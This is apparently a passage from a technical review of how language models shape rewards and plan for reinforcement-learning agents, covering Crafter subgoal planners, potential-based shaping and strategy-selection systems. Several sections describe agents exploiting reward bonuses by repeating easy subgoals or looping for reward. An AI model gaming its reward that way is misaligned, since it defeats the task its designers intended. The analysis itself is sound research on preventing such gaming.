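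A test on recorded videos can't measure this effect, because the recordings don't change in response to the reward. Continuing to collect judgements as the agent changes helps, and *RL-VLM-F* does this. In NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues saw performance collapse when they gathered all the preferences in advance. RoboReward addresses the same problem by using near-misses to teach the model what almost succeeding looks like. Rocamonde and colleagues recommend monitoring the trained agent independently of the model that rewarded it.

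### A goal leaves the route open

A reward that scores progress toward a described goal does not favour any particular way of reaching it. RoboReward's scale explicitly rates only the final state. If the instruction is to lift the cube, an arm that grips it from above and an arm that tips it against the wall and scoops it up both earn 5. The learning algorithm settles on whichever method it finds first or can improve most easily. Leaving the method open can be useful, as in the sweeping task, where the hand-written reward favoured an unnecessary grasp.

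Frame-by-frame scores influence the agent's route, but only by rewarding what the model rates as progress. Klissarov and colleagues show this in a small maze where the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The reward learned from a language model's preferences rose at the key and again at the door, and the agent learned the task in a fraction of the usual number of steps. The model in effect supplied subgoals for one route. If the maze also had a longer route without a door, the method would not compare the two routes.

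The same study contains the best evidence that these rewards estimate something a planner needs. The learned rewards correlated with a trained agent's value function, which gives the return the agent can expect from each state. The correlation was higher for well-trained agents than for beginners, and in Wordle it was almost perfect. But the estimate applies to a state the agent has already reached, and it doesn't measure how likely that agent is to learn the rest of the task within its training budget.

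VIPER rewards the agent for moving like the experts in its videos, so it favours a particular route, which the people who chose the videos decided.

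## Subgoal planners in Crafter: turning a plan into rewards

Subgoal planners supply some of the steps that a reward for reaching a goal leaves unspecified. While the agent trains, a language model suggests the next few subgoals, and the agent earns a bonus for completing them. Researchers often test these systems in Crafter, a small survival game like a two-dimensional Minecraft.

### Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter. The player walks around a 64-by-64 grid, seeing only the nearest cells, and has to eat, drink, sleep and survive zombies and skeletons. An episode ends when the player dies or after 10,000 steps. Every episode takes place in a new world, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a sequence of actions.

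Crafter has 22 achievements. Some stand alone, such as eating a cow. Others depend on a long chain of earlier ones, and the longest chain ends with collecting a diamond. The agent earns 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, plus or minus 0.1 for each health point gained or lost. Researchers also report a score:

$$S = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\Big) - 1$$

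Here *s*ᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement *i*. The logarithm gives rare achievements more weight. Raising the diamond rate from 0% to 1% adds 0.69 to the sum, about 13 times as much as raising the wood rate from 90% to 95%.

Crafter suits a study of planning because its rules fix what each achievement requires, so anyone can check whether a plan could work. The player also usually has more than one sensible thing to do next. A player in a meadow, for example, might gather wood for tools, plant a sapling for food or look for water.

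### Five goals in a list

*World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, by Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024; not the group behind MLREF), presents DLLM, a system that shows the basic mechanism. Every ten steps, a program describes in words what the player sees and is carrying, and whether the player is hungry or hurt. GPT-4 generates five goals from this description, such as "collect wood" or "place table". A small language model then converts each goal into an embedding.

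The agent earns its bonuses in imagination. Like DreamerV3, a well-known agent that uses no language model, DLLM learns a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen next, and trains its policy on short rollouts inside that model. DLLM's world model also predicts the embedding of a caption for each imagined step. If this embedding is close enough to a goal's, with a cosine above 0.5, the agent earns

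$$r = \alpha \, w \, i$$

where *w* is the cosine, *i* measures how novel the goal is and α sets the overall scale. Each goal pays only once per imagined rollout of 15 steps. The novelty figure falls as a goal keeps recurring, so "collect wood" gradually stops paying.

If GPT-4 names "collect iron" and "attack cow" and both are equally novel, the agent earns the same bonus for either, even though iron leads to two more tools and a diamond while the cow provides only food. The prompt includes an instruction to "consider the feasibility of each action in the current state", along with its importance. But GPT-4 returns only a comma-separated list, so the reward contains no estimate of feasibility or importance.

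Liu and colleagues found that 39% of GPT-4's goals were impossible in the agent's current situation, and 11% were impossible anywhere in Crafter. GPT-3.5 suggested fewer of both kinds (21% and 8%), yet the agent scored slightly higher with GPT-4. An impossible goal probably does little harm, because the agent can't trigger the bonus. GPT-4 also suggested a larger share of useful goals, meaning ones that were achievable and not yet done in that episode (38%, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5).

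With GPT-4, DLLM scored 26.4% after one million steps, compared with 14.5% for DreamerV3 and 21.8% for Achievement Distillation, the strongest other method at that point. After five million steps, DLLM scored 38.1%, while human experts score 50.5%. Its average reward was then 15.4, slightly above the experts' 14.3, so it unlocked the common achievements very reliably but the rare ones less often than people do.

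Doubling the scale of the bonuses made performance collapse. Performance also fell significantly when the agent could receive the bonus for the same goal more than once in a rollout, and it fell when GPT-4 suggested goals without any description of the agent's situation.

*Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that ranking the goals would help. They had a language model write a program that picks three goals at a time and gives each a priority weight, which the model revises every two million steps. On a faster version of Crafter, their agent scored 43.9% after ten million steps with the weights and 35.3% without them. The weights are an input to the agent's policy, not part of its reward. They show which goal the model would pursue first, and nobody checks them against the agent's chances of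 success.

### A graph of what each subgoal requires

Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why such plans fail. The model doesn't know the environment's rules well enough, and a model that checks its own plan tends to miss its own mistakes. Their system, SGA-ACR, gives the model a graph of the rules and splits the planning among three prompts. (These researchers are not the group behind MineCLIP.)

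Before training starts, the language model DeepSeek-V3 reads Crafter's paper and part of its source code. It lists 22 subgoals, what each requires and what changes when the agent achieves it. The route to a diamond runs through these entries, simplified here:

```
collect wood                                  -> place table
collect wood AND place table                  -> make wood pickaxe
make wood pickaxe                             -> collect stone, collect coal
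collect stone                                 -> place furnace
collect stone AND collect wood AND place table -> make stone pickaxe
make stone pickaxe                            -> collect iron
collect coal AND collect iron
  AND collect wood AND place furnace          -> make iron pickaxe
make iron pickaxe                             -> collect diamond
```

The graph also has OR links for cases where any one of several things is enough, such as a wood, stone or iron sword for fighting a zombie. These links appear only for the two kinds of enemy, so the graph contains one route to each tool or material. Fan and colleagues compared the graph with the game's rules and found that the dependencies agreed. The text version that the planner reads lists what the agent needs but not how much, so a plan can satisfy the graph and still leave the agent without enough wood.

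### Proposing, criticizing and refining a plan

During training, the much smaller model Qwen3-8B makes a new plan every 100 steps, or sooner if the agent finishes the old one. It works in three roles:

- The actor reads the graph and a description of the scene, and proposes three plans of three subgoals each, with a one-sentence reason for each plan.
- The critic compares every subgoal's requirements with the agent's situation and marks the subgoal feasible or infeasible. It comments on how well each plan serves the aim of unlocking achievements, ranks the three plans, and states whether the best one needs changes.
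- The refiner runs only if the critic asks for changes. It can combine parts of all three plans.

In one published example, the player stands near a tree with no tools. The actor proposes three plans: collect wood, place a table and make a wood sword; collect stone, place a furnace and make a stone sword; or collect a sapling, plant it and eat the plant. The critic rejects the stone step in the second plan because the player has no pickaxe, ranks the wood plan first and asks for no changes.

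The critic's judgments are not always this sound. In a second example, it calls a zombie fight infeasible for lack of a sword, then notes in the same sentence that the player has one. In a third, the actor proposes the sapling plan again, and the critic marks planting as infeasible because the player isn't holding a sapling. Collecting a sapling is the first step of the plan, which the critic took into account in the first example.

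The finished plan's embedding becomes part of the policy's input, so the agent can learn to act differently under different plans. The plan also affects the agent's reward through a separate program, the subgoal tracker, which compares each description of the scene with the previous one. If the changes match what a planned subgoal should produce, such as a new table in view, the agent receives an extra reward of 0.2, but only once per subgoal in each plan.

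The tracker also reports back to the planner. It keeps a success rate for each subgoal,

$$\omega(v) = \frac{N^{a}(v)}{N^{p}(v)}$$

where *N*ᵖ counts how often subgoal *v* appeared in a plan and *N*ᵃ counts how often the agent achieved it. If "collect iron" has appeared in 200 plans and the agent has achieved it 30 times, the graph shows 15% beside it. This is meant to steer the planner toward subgoals the agent can already manage and then gradually to harder ones.

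### SGA-ACR's results

Fan and colleagues compared the system with two other planners that guide a learning agent, AdaRefiner and Causal-aware LLMs, and with agents that use no language model:

| | Score, 1M steps | Reward, 1M steps | Score, 5M steps | Reward, 5M steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA-ACR | 17.6% | 11.1 | 29.6% | 13.3 |
| AdaRefiner | 14.3% | 10.1 | 26.8% | 12.5 |
| Causal-aware LLMs | 13.2% | 10.3 | 27.7% | 12.7 |
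| PPO | 14.9% | 10.2 | – | – |
| DreamerV3 | 14.5% | 11.7 | – | – |

The PPO row is the most informative because SGA-ACR uses the same learning algorithm and image network. The planning adds 2.7 points to the score at one million steps, with standard deviations between 1 and 1.5 points. Most of the benefit is in the later achievements. SGA-ACR was the only system in the comparison to make any iron tools within a million steps.

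DLLM is not among the baselines, but its published scores are higher at both budgets. DLLM also has a world model and used GPT-4, so the higher scores don't show that its unranked list is the better plan.

SGA-ACR did about as well with Qwen3-8B as with larger Qwen3 models of up to 235 billion parameters, while the other two planners improved with larger models. The graph apparently supplies knowledge that the other planners have to get from a stronger model.

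The researchers also removed or changed parts of the system. These are the scores after one million steps:

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| No success rates in the graph | 16.8% |
| No bonus for subgoals | 16.1% |
| Bonus every time, not only the first | 15.5% |
| No refiner | 15.3% |
| No graph | 14.8% |
| Random choice among the actor's plans | 14.0% |
| No critic | 13.9% |
| No graph and no other facts about the game | 13.1% |

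The last four versions score below plain PPO, though only barely for the version without a graph, so bad plans may be worse than no plans. Choosing among the plans seems to matter more than the bonus for following them, since choosing at random lowers the score by 3.6 points and removing the bonus lowers it by 1.5.

### Feasible or infeasible

Of the systems described so far, SGA-ACR comes closest to choosing among courses of behaviour. It writes three plans, checks whether the agent can carry them out, and picks one before the agent acts on any of them. But the critic only gives a yes or no on whether a plan's requirements are in place, so a plan that meets them all passes even if the agent nearly always fails at it.

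Such a check can miss that a plan takes too long. In the first example, the critic called the sapling plan feasible. But according to Hafner, a sapling takes many hundreds of steps to ripen, and SGA-ACR replaces an unfinished plan after 100 steps, so the agent had no chance of eating the plant in time.

The success rates are closer to probabilities, but they average over every situation in which the subgoal appeared in a plan, so iron gets the same percentage whether it is one step away or out of sight. A subgoal listed third in a plan counts as planned even if the agent never completes the first. As the rule is written, the achieved count rises every time completion is detected, so an agent that repeats a subgoal within one plan can push the rate above 100%.

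The system also doesn't calculate anything with these rates. It shows them to the models, which may or may not use them. Removing them lowered the score by 0.8 points, less than one standard deviation, so the experiment gives little evidence that the choice of plan depends on them. The critic judges a plan's worth in a sentence and gives no number for its expected value. The plans also cover only the next 100 steps, and comparing whole strategies by value is a larger task.

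### A bonus that the agent has to pay back

Rewarding the agent every time it completed a subgoal gave a lower score (15.5%) than not rewarding subgoals at all (16.1%). Fan and colleagues explain that the agent learns to repeat easy subgoals. The problem is older than language models. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress toward a goal. The cyclist rode in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

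The remedy is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it earns its usual reward plus

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

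$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big]$$

The term γΦ(*s*₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(*s*₂). Only the two ends survive. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and for an episode of *T* steps it comes to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

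The second term is the same for every policy that starts in *s*₀. If the episode never ends, the first term goes to zero as long as Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. If the episode ends, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. In both cases, the shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀), so the best policy stays the best however poor the potential is.

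An invented example shows the difference. An agent can reach iron in 20 steps, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Fetching a stone off the route first would delay the iron until step 24, and the agent doesn't need the stone. A planner nevertheless suggests picking it up, which the agent can do from step 2 onward. The agent can also drop the stone and pick it up again repeatedly. The discount factor is 0.95 and the bonus is 0.2, both as in SGA-ACR. In the potential-based version, Φ is 0.2 while the agent holds the stone and 0 otherwise.

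| Return | Straight to the iron | Stone, then iron | Pick up and drop the stone forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Bonus for every pick-up | 0.36 | 0.47 | 1.85 |
| Bonus for the first pick-up only | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Potential-based | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0 |

With a bonus for every pick-up, the best policy never goes near the iron. In the potential-based version, picking up the stone gives a reward of 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. Dropping it one step later gives −0.2, which discounts to −0.19, so the two cancel exactly. If the agent instead carries the stone to the iron, it loses 0.01 per step while holding the stone and the rest when the episode ends.

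The third row describes a bonus like SGA-ACR's. It stops the endless repetition, but the agent still makes a pointless detour. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise argues that one-time bonuses prevent the agent from accumulating rewards but can still change which course it prefers. Fan and colleagues write that their first-time rule gives the agent an incentive "without compromising optimality", but the example shows why that doesn't follow. Their rule also resets with each plan, so the agent can earn the bonus for a subgoal again whenever the planner repeats it.

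In *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024) propose a bonus whenever a language model judges that the agent has achieved a subgoal, such as picking up a key. They acknowledge that this bonus may change the best policy.

The guarantee also limits what a planner can do with a potential. A potential can lead an agent to one route sooner than another, which may determine what the agent learns in limited training. But it can't make a route optimal if that route is worse under the environment's reward, even if the planner has a good reason to prefer it that the reward doesn't capture.

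### What happens when the subgoal changes

A subgoal planner needs a potential that depends on the current subgoal as well as the state. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, build one from a language model's scores. The model reads a description of the state *s* and the current subgoal *g*, and estimates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing it. The potential Φ(*s*, *g*) is this score times a constant *c*, and the shaping reward is

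$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', g) - \Phi(s, g)$$

They state that this leaves the best policies unchanged, however wrong the scores are, and that Eureka and Text2Reward offer no such guarantee. They are right about Eureka and Text2Reward, whose rewards can take any form. Their own guarantee holds as long as the subgoal stays the same.

Both terms of the formula contain the old subgoal *g*. Suppose the agent completes it on arriving in state *s*₁, and the planner switches to *g*′. The first step contributes +γΦ(*s*₁, *g*), and the next contributes −γΦ(*s*₁, *g*′). These no longer cancel. Each switch, at step *t*, leaves a remainder in the sum:

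$$\gamma^{t}\big[\Phi(s_t, g) - \Phi(s_t, g')\big]$$

At a typical switch, the agent has just finished *g*, which scores about 1, and has hardly begun *g*′, which scores about 0. The remainder is then about *c*, discounted, so the agent keeps a bonus for finishing the subgoal. Potential-based shaping was supposed to replace this kind of bonus.

This is enough to change the best policy. Suppose the plan in the stone example is "pick up the stone", then "reach the iron". Let *c* be 0.2, and let the model score each subgoal 1 once it is done and 0 before, except that the final state has zero potential. The agent earns 0.19 for picking up the stone, and the subgoal changes before any of that reward is subtracted. Fetching the stone first is now worth 0.46, while going straight to the iron is still worth 0.36, so the detour is the better choice.

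Hounwanou and colleagues address the change of subgoal in one sentence of their proof, where they state that the rule for switching subgoals does not affect the argument. Their published algorithm uses the old subgoal in both terms of the reward and switches afterwards, so the remainder also occurs in practice.

The repair is to use the new subgoal in the first term:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', g') - \Phi(s, g)$$

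The agent then gives up the same potential on leaving a state that it gained on arriving, so the sum telescopes again. This treats the subgoal as part of the state, which is also how Bahrpeyma classifies potentials that depend on the current step of a plan. But if the old subgoal was 90% complete and the new one scores 0, the agent loses 0.9*c* for finishing the old one. A potential that also counts the subgoals already finished would avoid this, for instance *c* times the sum of the number finished and the current score.

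The tests in the paper could not have revealed the problem. One is a numerical check on a three-state world where the subgoal never changes, and in it four different potentials all left the best policy unchanged. The check also does not set the final state's potential to zero. With Φ equal to 1 everywhere, the reported value of 0.71 is the true value, 0.90, minus 1 at the start plus 0.81 at the end. This did not change the best policy for the potentials tested, but it could for others. With a potential of −3 on the final state and 0 elsewhere, finishing would be worth −1.53 and moving back and forth between the other two states would be worth −0.47, so the best policy would be never to finish.

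A second test evaluated only the plans. On 20 tasks in simple grid worlds, plans from the model Qwen-2.5 14B included 55% of the subgoals that people had written down. The model's plans averaged eight steps, compared with fewer than four in the human plans.

The third test trained agents to fetch a key and open a door, with three runs of 30,000 steps each. The agents with a planner succeeded in 9% of episodes and those without one in 28%, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference means little. The researchers had turned off the shaping because scoring every state on their hardware would have taken weeks. The subgoal never changed in these runs either, because the planner wrote instructions such as "Turn left to face east again", while the program that checks for completion searched for phrases like "unlock the door".

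## Strategist: proposing several strategies before training

SGA-ACR compares three plans before the agent acts on any of them, but each plan covers only the next 100 steps of a game. *Strategic Planning* (Ruiz Luyten, Berthon and Van Der Schaar, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole strategies, before the agent has learned anything. In its system, called the Strategist agent, a language model writes several high-level plans for a task and breaks them into steps, which the system uses to shape the reward for an ordinary learning algorithm. For a resource-gathering task, one plan might be to collect the resource directly, and another to build infrastructure first and produce more later. The two plans call for different behaviour rather than different weightings of the same reward terms.

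Ruiz Luyten and colleagues call their approach top-down. The Strategist agent gets its high-level structure from what the language model already knows about the domain. In conventional reinforcement learning, which works from the bottom up, the agent starts with single actions and has to find any longer course of behaviour by trial and error. This is slow when rewards are sparse and may fail when exploration is limited. Hierarchical reinforcement learning partly solves this by giving the agent larger actions, called options, such as "go to the door". But either a designer picks the options ad hoc or the agent has to discover them from data, which again requires a lot of exploration.

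### The Strategy Problem

The paper defines the planner's job as the Strategy Problem, which is to find distributions over policies that balance specificity and value. A distribution over policies gives each policy a probability, so it can represent a plan that leaves details open. For example, "build tools first" rules out every policy that never builds a tool, but doesn't specify which tree to cut down or which path to take.

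A hypothetical example shows why the two quantities trade off. Suppose an agent could end up with any of 1,000 policies, and each strategy gives equal probability to the policies it allows.

| Strategy | Policies allowed | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Do anything | 1,000 | 3 |
| Build tools first | 50 | 12 |
| Make a pickaxe, then mine the north hill | 2 | 25 if the hill has ore, 1 if not |

The first strategy can't be wrong, but it gives the agent no guidance. The last gives a lot of guidance, but its value depends on a fact that the planner may not know. A distribution that puts all its probability on the best policy would have the highest value, but finding that policy is the learning problem the agent started with. A useful strategy is therefore narrow enough to shorten the search and broad enough to still work if the planner is wrong about the hill.

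The average return in this table also doesn't measure how easy a strategy is to learn. A learning algorithm searches among the 50 tool-building policies rather than drawing one at random, and it may find a good one quickly or never. A strategy with a poor average can still be the best choice if its good policies are easy to learn, and one with a high average can be useless if the agent can't begin to learn it. A planner therefore also has to consider feasibility. The paper's abstract mentions only specificity and value, although the estimate of value could take feasibility into account.

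### From a strategy to a reward

The language model organizes its knowledge of the domain into a structured set of strategies and subgoals. The system then uses reward shaping to turn this text into numerical rewards that a standard algorithm can learn from.

In an invented example for the gathering task, the reward for direct gathering might give the agent a bonus for reaching a tree and another for each log. The reward for the tool-building strategy might give bonuses for the first three logs, for a workbench, for an axe and for returning to the trees with the axe. The rewards differ because each starts from a decision about behaviour. Eureka writes the reward first, and the behaviour becomes known only after training.

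The tool-building plan is also a strategy in Hüyük and Doshi-Velez's sense, because its early steps are worth taking only for the sake of later ones. Logs used to build a workbench no longer count toward the agent's total. The ordinary reward therefore discourages an agent early in training from building one, and the agent may never learn how useful an axe is. A shaping bonus can offset the early loss long enough for the agent to use the axe.

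As with the subgoal planners in Crafter, a plain bonus may lead the agent to build workbenches just to collect the bonus, while a potential-based bonus can't make tool-building the best policy if direct gathering earns more under the task's own reward.

Ruiz Luyten and colleagues report that their agent converged significantly faster than conventional PPO and discovered behaviours that traditional methods often miss. This is good evidence that a language model's knowledge of strategy can help a learning agent. But PPO receives none of this knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the system caused the gain. It could come from considering several strategies, choosing a good one, using subgoals, or simply having a denser reward. A version that trains on one of the proposed strategies at random, like the one Fan and colleagues tried with SGA-ACR's short plans, would help separate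 these explanations.

### Feasibility against value

According to the lay summary of *Strategic Planning*, the system "first identifies promising approaches" and then breaks them into steps. How promising an approach is depends on how likely the agent is to learn it and on what it earns if the agent succeeds. The two can point in opposite directions, as in this illustration with invented numbers, where the agent has enough training budget for one strategy:

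| | Gather directly | Build tools first |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of learning it | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Return if learned | 10 | 30 |
| Return if not learned | 2 | 2 |
| Expected value | 9.2 | 9.0 |

With *p* for the probability, *V* for the return after success and *L* for the return after failure, the last row is

$$\text{expected value} = pV + (1-p)L$$

The expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 for direct gathering and 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 2 = 9.0 for tools. A planner that considers only the possible return would build tools, because 30 is three times 10, while one that computes the expected value would gather directly, though the margin is very small.

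If the probability of learning to build tools is instead 0.30, the expected value of that strategy rises to 10.4, and the planner should switch to it. The two strategies have equal expected value at a probability of about 0.257, so an error of less than one percentage point in the original estimate can reverse the choice.

A language model that has only a description of the task is unlikely to be that precise. The designers couldn't easily measure the probability themselves either, because each attempt to learn the strategy is a complete training run that either works or doesn't. To estimate a probability of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.01, they would need about 1,900 runs. Even Eureka, a compute-intensive method, trains at most 400 policies for a task.

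### What a wrong estimate costs

An error that reverses the choice is not necessarily expensive. If the true probability is 0.25 and the planner believes 0.30, it builds tools and loses 0.2 of expected value. Near the point where two strategies are level, either one will do. Larger errors are more serious:

| True probability for tools | Planner's estimate | Choice | Expected value of the choice | Loss |
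|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | Tools | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | Tools | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | Direct gathering | 9.2 | 9.6 |

The last row has the largest loss, which is also the hardest to notice. When the planner is overcautious, its agent gathers wood successfully and earns 10 most of the time, so nothing looks wrong, whereas an overconfident planner's mistake soon shows when its agent fails to make an axe. A system that revises its strategies after training can correct overconfidence, but it will correct overcaution only if it sometimes tries a strategy that it doesn't predict will be the best.

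Errors in the estimated probability also matter more for ambitious strategies. Changing the probability by 0.01 changes the expected value of building tools by 0.28, but that of direct gathering by only 0.08. The probability is usually harder for the model to estimate for the ambitious strategy, since more steps could go wrong.

Listing more strategies makes some of this worse. Suppose a planner considers ten risky strategies that are each worth 9, and its estimates are unbiased but noisy, with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 12. If the planner also has a familiar strategy that it knows is worth exactly 10, it will pick one of the risky ones about 97% of the time, because choosing the highest of many noisy estimates favours the strategies it has overestimated.

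One remedy is to use more of the budget for training and less for prediction. If designers could fully train both strategies in the table and keep the better policy, the expected value would be 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 9.2 = 14.4. That is well above the value of either strategy alone, and it requires no estimates. The case for choosing beforehand is therefore strongest where each attempt is slow, expensive or dangerous. Ruiz Luyten and colleagues make their case with examples from medical treatment and business strategy, where nobody can run the alternatives a few hundred times to see which works.

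### A separate reward for each kind of teammate

Some systems instead list strategies to prepare an agent for new partners. An agent that has always trained with the same partner may be unable to work with a different one. In a shared kitchen, for instance, it might have learned to wait at the stove for chopped onions, and it will wait forever if the new partner also expects someone else to chop them. One remedy is to train the agent with partners that have a wide range of habits.

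In 2025, Li, Yuan and colleagues, in *LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-agent Coordination*, used a language model to invent those habits. Earlier methods made partners differ by randomizing them or by adding a mathematical penalty for similarity, which often produced differences that meant nothing. In the new method, SemDiv, each round has four steps:

1. The language model describes a new way of coordinating in plain language.
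2. It turns the description into a reward function, and the system trains a teammate on that reward.
3. The system checks that the teammate's behaviour is meaningful, new and in line with the description.
4. The agents train a policy for working with this teammate.

When the agents later meet an unfamiliar partner, they use language-based reasoning to pick the most suitable of their policies. Li and colleagues tested SemDiv in four environments, with five unseen teammates in each, and report better coordination than earlier methods. The generated teammates also showed behaviours that those methods couldn't produce.

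Like the Strategist agent, SemDiv states a strategy first and then writes a reward for it. It repeats this to build a list of strategies, each with its own reward. But the published steps don't include ranking the strategies by how much reward they would earn, and a ranking would be counterproductive here because an agent can't choose its partners and has to prepare for mediocre ones too. The check in the third step removes behaviours that the teammate failed to learn, but only after training. The final choice depends on which policy suits the partner.

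Later results from *PopGen* (2026) cast doubt on how well rewards capture the described behaviour. *PopGen* also has a language model invent descriptions of diverse partners, but it then writes each partner as a program that picks actions directly, and an advisor guides the revisions. These programs followed the descriptions more faithfully than partners trained on model-written rewards, especially in discrete environments, where the agent picks from a fixed set of moves. Agents trained with these programs also cooperated more robustly.

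Reward hacking is one likely reason. A teammate rewarded for chopping the onions and then letting the other player cook might chop one onion over and over. Similarly, a planner like the Strategist agent may choose the right strategy but write a reward that trains a different behaviour, and the disappointing result will then look like evidence against the strategy. Writing the intended behaviour directly as code avoids this, but people use reinforcement learning largely for tasks where nobody can write that code, such as controlling 20 joints of a robot hand.

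### STRATEGIST: comparing strategies by playing them

A system that can carry out a strategy without any training can compare strategies by trying them. Light, Cai and colleagues (2024) built such a system for games, called STRATEGIST, and describe it in *Strategist*. It is unrelated to the Strategist agent of Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, despite the similar name.

Strategist plays two games. In the Game of Pure Strategy (GOPS), two players bid cards from their hands for a series of prize cards. In The Resistance: Avalon, players have hidden identities, and a good team tries to complete quests while an evil team secretly sabotages them. A strategy for choosing moves is a short Python function, called a value heuristic, that estimates how well each player will do from a given position. A strategy for conversation in Avalon is a worksheet of questions that the agent answers before it speaks,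 such as which players it suspects and why.

One published heuristic for GOPS adds a player's score so far to the total of the cards still in hand. Suppose a player has 7 points and holds 2, 5 and 6. Winning a 3-point prize with the 6 gives 10 + 7 = 17, while playing the 2 and losing the prize gives 7 + 11 = 18, so the player should let it go. Winning a 5-point prize with the 6 gives 12 + 7 = 19, so the player should bid high. This function amounts to a strategy of bidding high only when the prize is worth more than the extra card value used to win it. The system refines it with Monte Carlo tree search, here over the actual moves of the game.

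The language model improves the strategies in small steps. It reads about the positions in past games where the heuristic was most mistaken and proposes ideas for changes. The system adds these to a queue and scores each by how useful the model expects it to be. The system picks an idea, the model applies it to an existing strategy, and the new strategy plays against others. The system then updates the idea's score based on how much the strategy improved. As in RF-Agent's tree, the system tends to pick ideas that have worked well or that it has rarely tried.

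The queue therefore contains estimates made in advance and corrected by experience, which a planner needs. But these estimates are for edits to a strategy, such as "penalize wasting high cards", rather than for whole strategies.

The system judges the strategies themselves by a tournament in which the ten best play each other, all with the same amount of look-ahead. Each strategy's score is its average result. The designers write no reward because the rules of the game already determine who wins.

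### What the game experiments found

Light and colleagues compared STRATEGIST with other search methods, including Eureka's greedy search. All of them used GPT-3.5 and produced the same number of strategies. In GOPS, the strategies from STRATEGIST beat their opponents by 1.5 points on average, while those from greedy search lost by 0.54. Best-first search, which keeps several good strategies from any round, came out about even, at 0.09. The margins of error are wide (0.99 for STRATEGIST), and the win rates in Avalon were closer, at 59% for STRATEGIST and 47% for greedy search. Still, the result is consistent with the criticism of greedy search in *REvolve*.

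Another experiment kept the search the same and compared feedback from a language model that read the strategies with feedback from games. With the model's comments, the resulting GOPS strategies lost to the others by 0.27 points on average. With games against a fixed opponent they won by 0.09, and with games against a varied population they won by 0.87. The spread between strategies was again large, but the three feedback sources ranked in the same order in Avalon. The critic was GPT-3.5, which is a very old model now, so a current one would probably do better. The experiment still supports testing a strategy over asking a model's opinion of it, at least when a test takes seconds.

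Light and colleagues also trained neural networks in the style of AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, and DeepRole, an earlier Avalon player. With 160 practice games each, STRATEGIST won 38% of its Avalon games to the AlphaGo-style network's 30%, and 44% to the DeepRole-style network's 33%. Such networks normally learn from far more games, and these improved when given more. The comparison therefore shows that a language model helps early in training, but it provides little evidence about which method ends up stronger.

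Ten people then played 30 games of Avalon, each person at a table with five STRATEGIST agents. The people won 36.7% of their games and the agents 33.3%, which is no real difference with so few games. The paper claims in its list of contributions that STRATEGIST wins more often than human players, but its own table contradicts this. The participants rated the agents as better than people at hiding their identity but worse at reasoning and cooperation. The voting records support the first rating, since people's votes varied with their secret role, while the agents' votes varied much less and so revealed less about their roles.

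STRATEGIST compares strategies by value more thoroughly than any of the reward-writing systems, partly because feasibility is rarely a concern. The program can execute any heuristic that runs, so no strategy fails because the agent can't learn it. In contrast, a robot arm that has to tip a cube against a wall may never learn to do so.

### Strategy-Guided Exploration

Feasibility matters again when the agent has to learn, even if the agent is itself a language model. Developers train such agents to write code or operate a phone, typically with a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, GRPO, makes a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 0.125, so GRPO reinforces the successful attempt. If all eight fail, they all equal the average and the agent learns nothing.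 Training therefore tends to make a model more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally.

Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* that turning up the randomness of the model's output doesn't help much. In one of their examples, the agent has to create a text file in a phone app, and the only way to change the file type is through a drop-down menu. In 16 ordinary attempts at this step, the agent tried to do the same thing each time, tapping slightly different points on the file-name extension, and never opened the menu.

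Their method, Strategy-Guided Exploration (SGE), has the model write a short strategy before every action and applies the extra randomness only to the strategy. The model then writes the action with the usual low randomness, so that it carries out the unusual idea competently. With this change, the 16 attempts spread out over the whole dialogue box, and one opened the menu. The prompt may also include a strategy from an earlier attempt, either a failed one with an instruction to criticize it and write a different one, or a successful one as inspiration.

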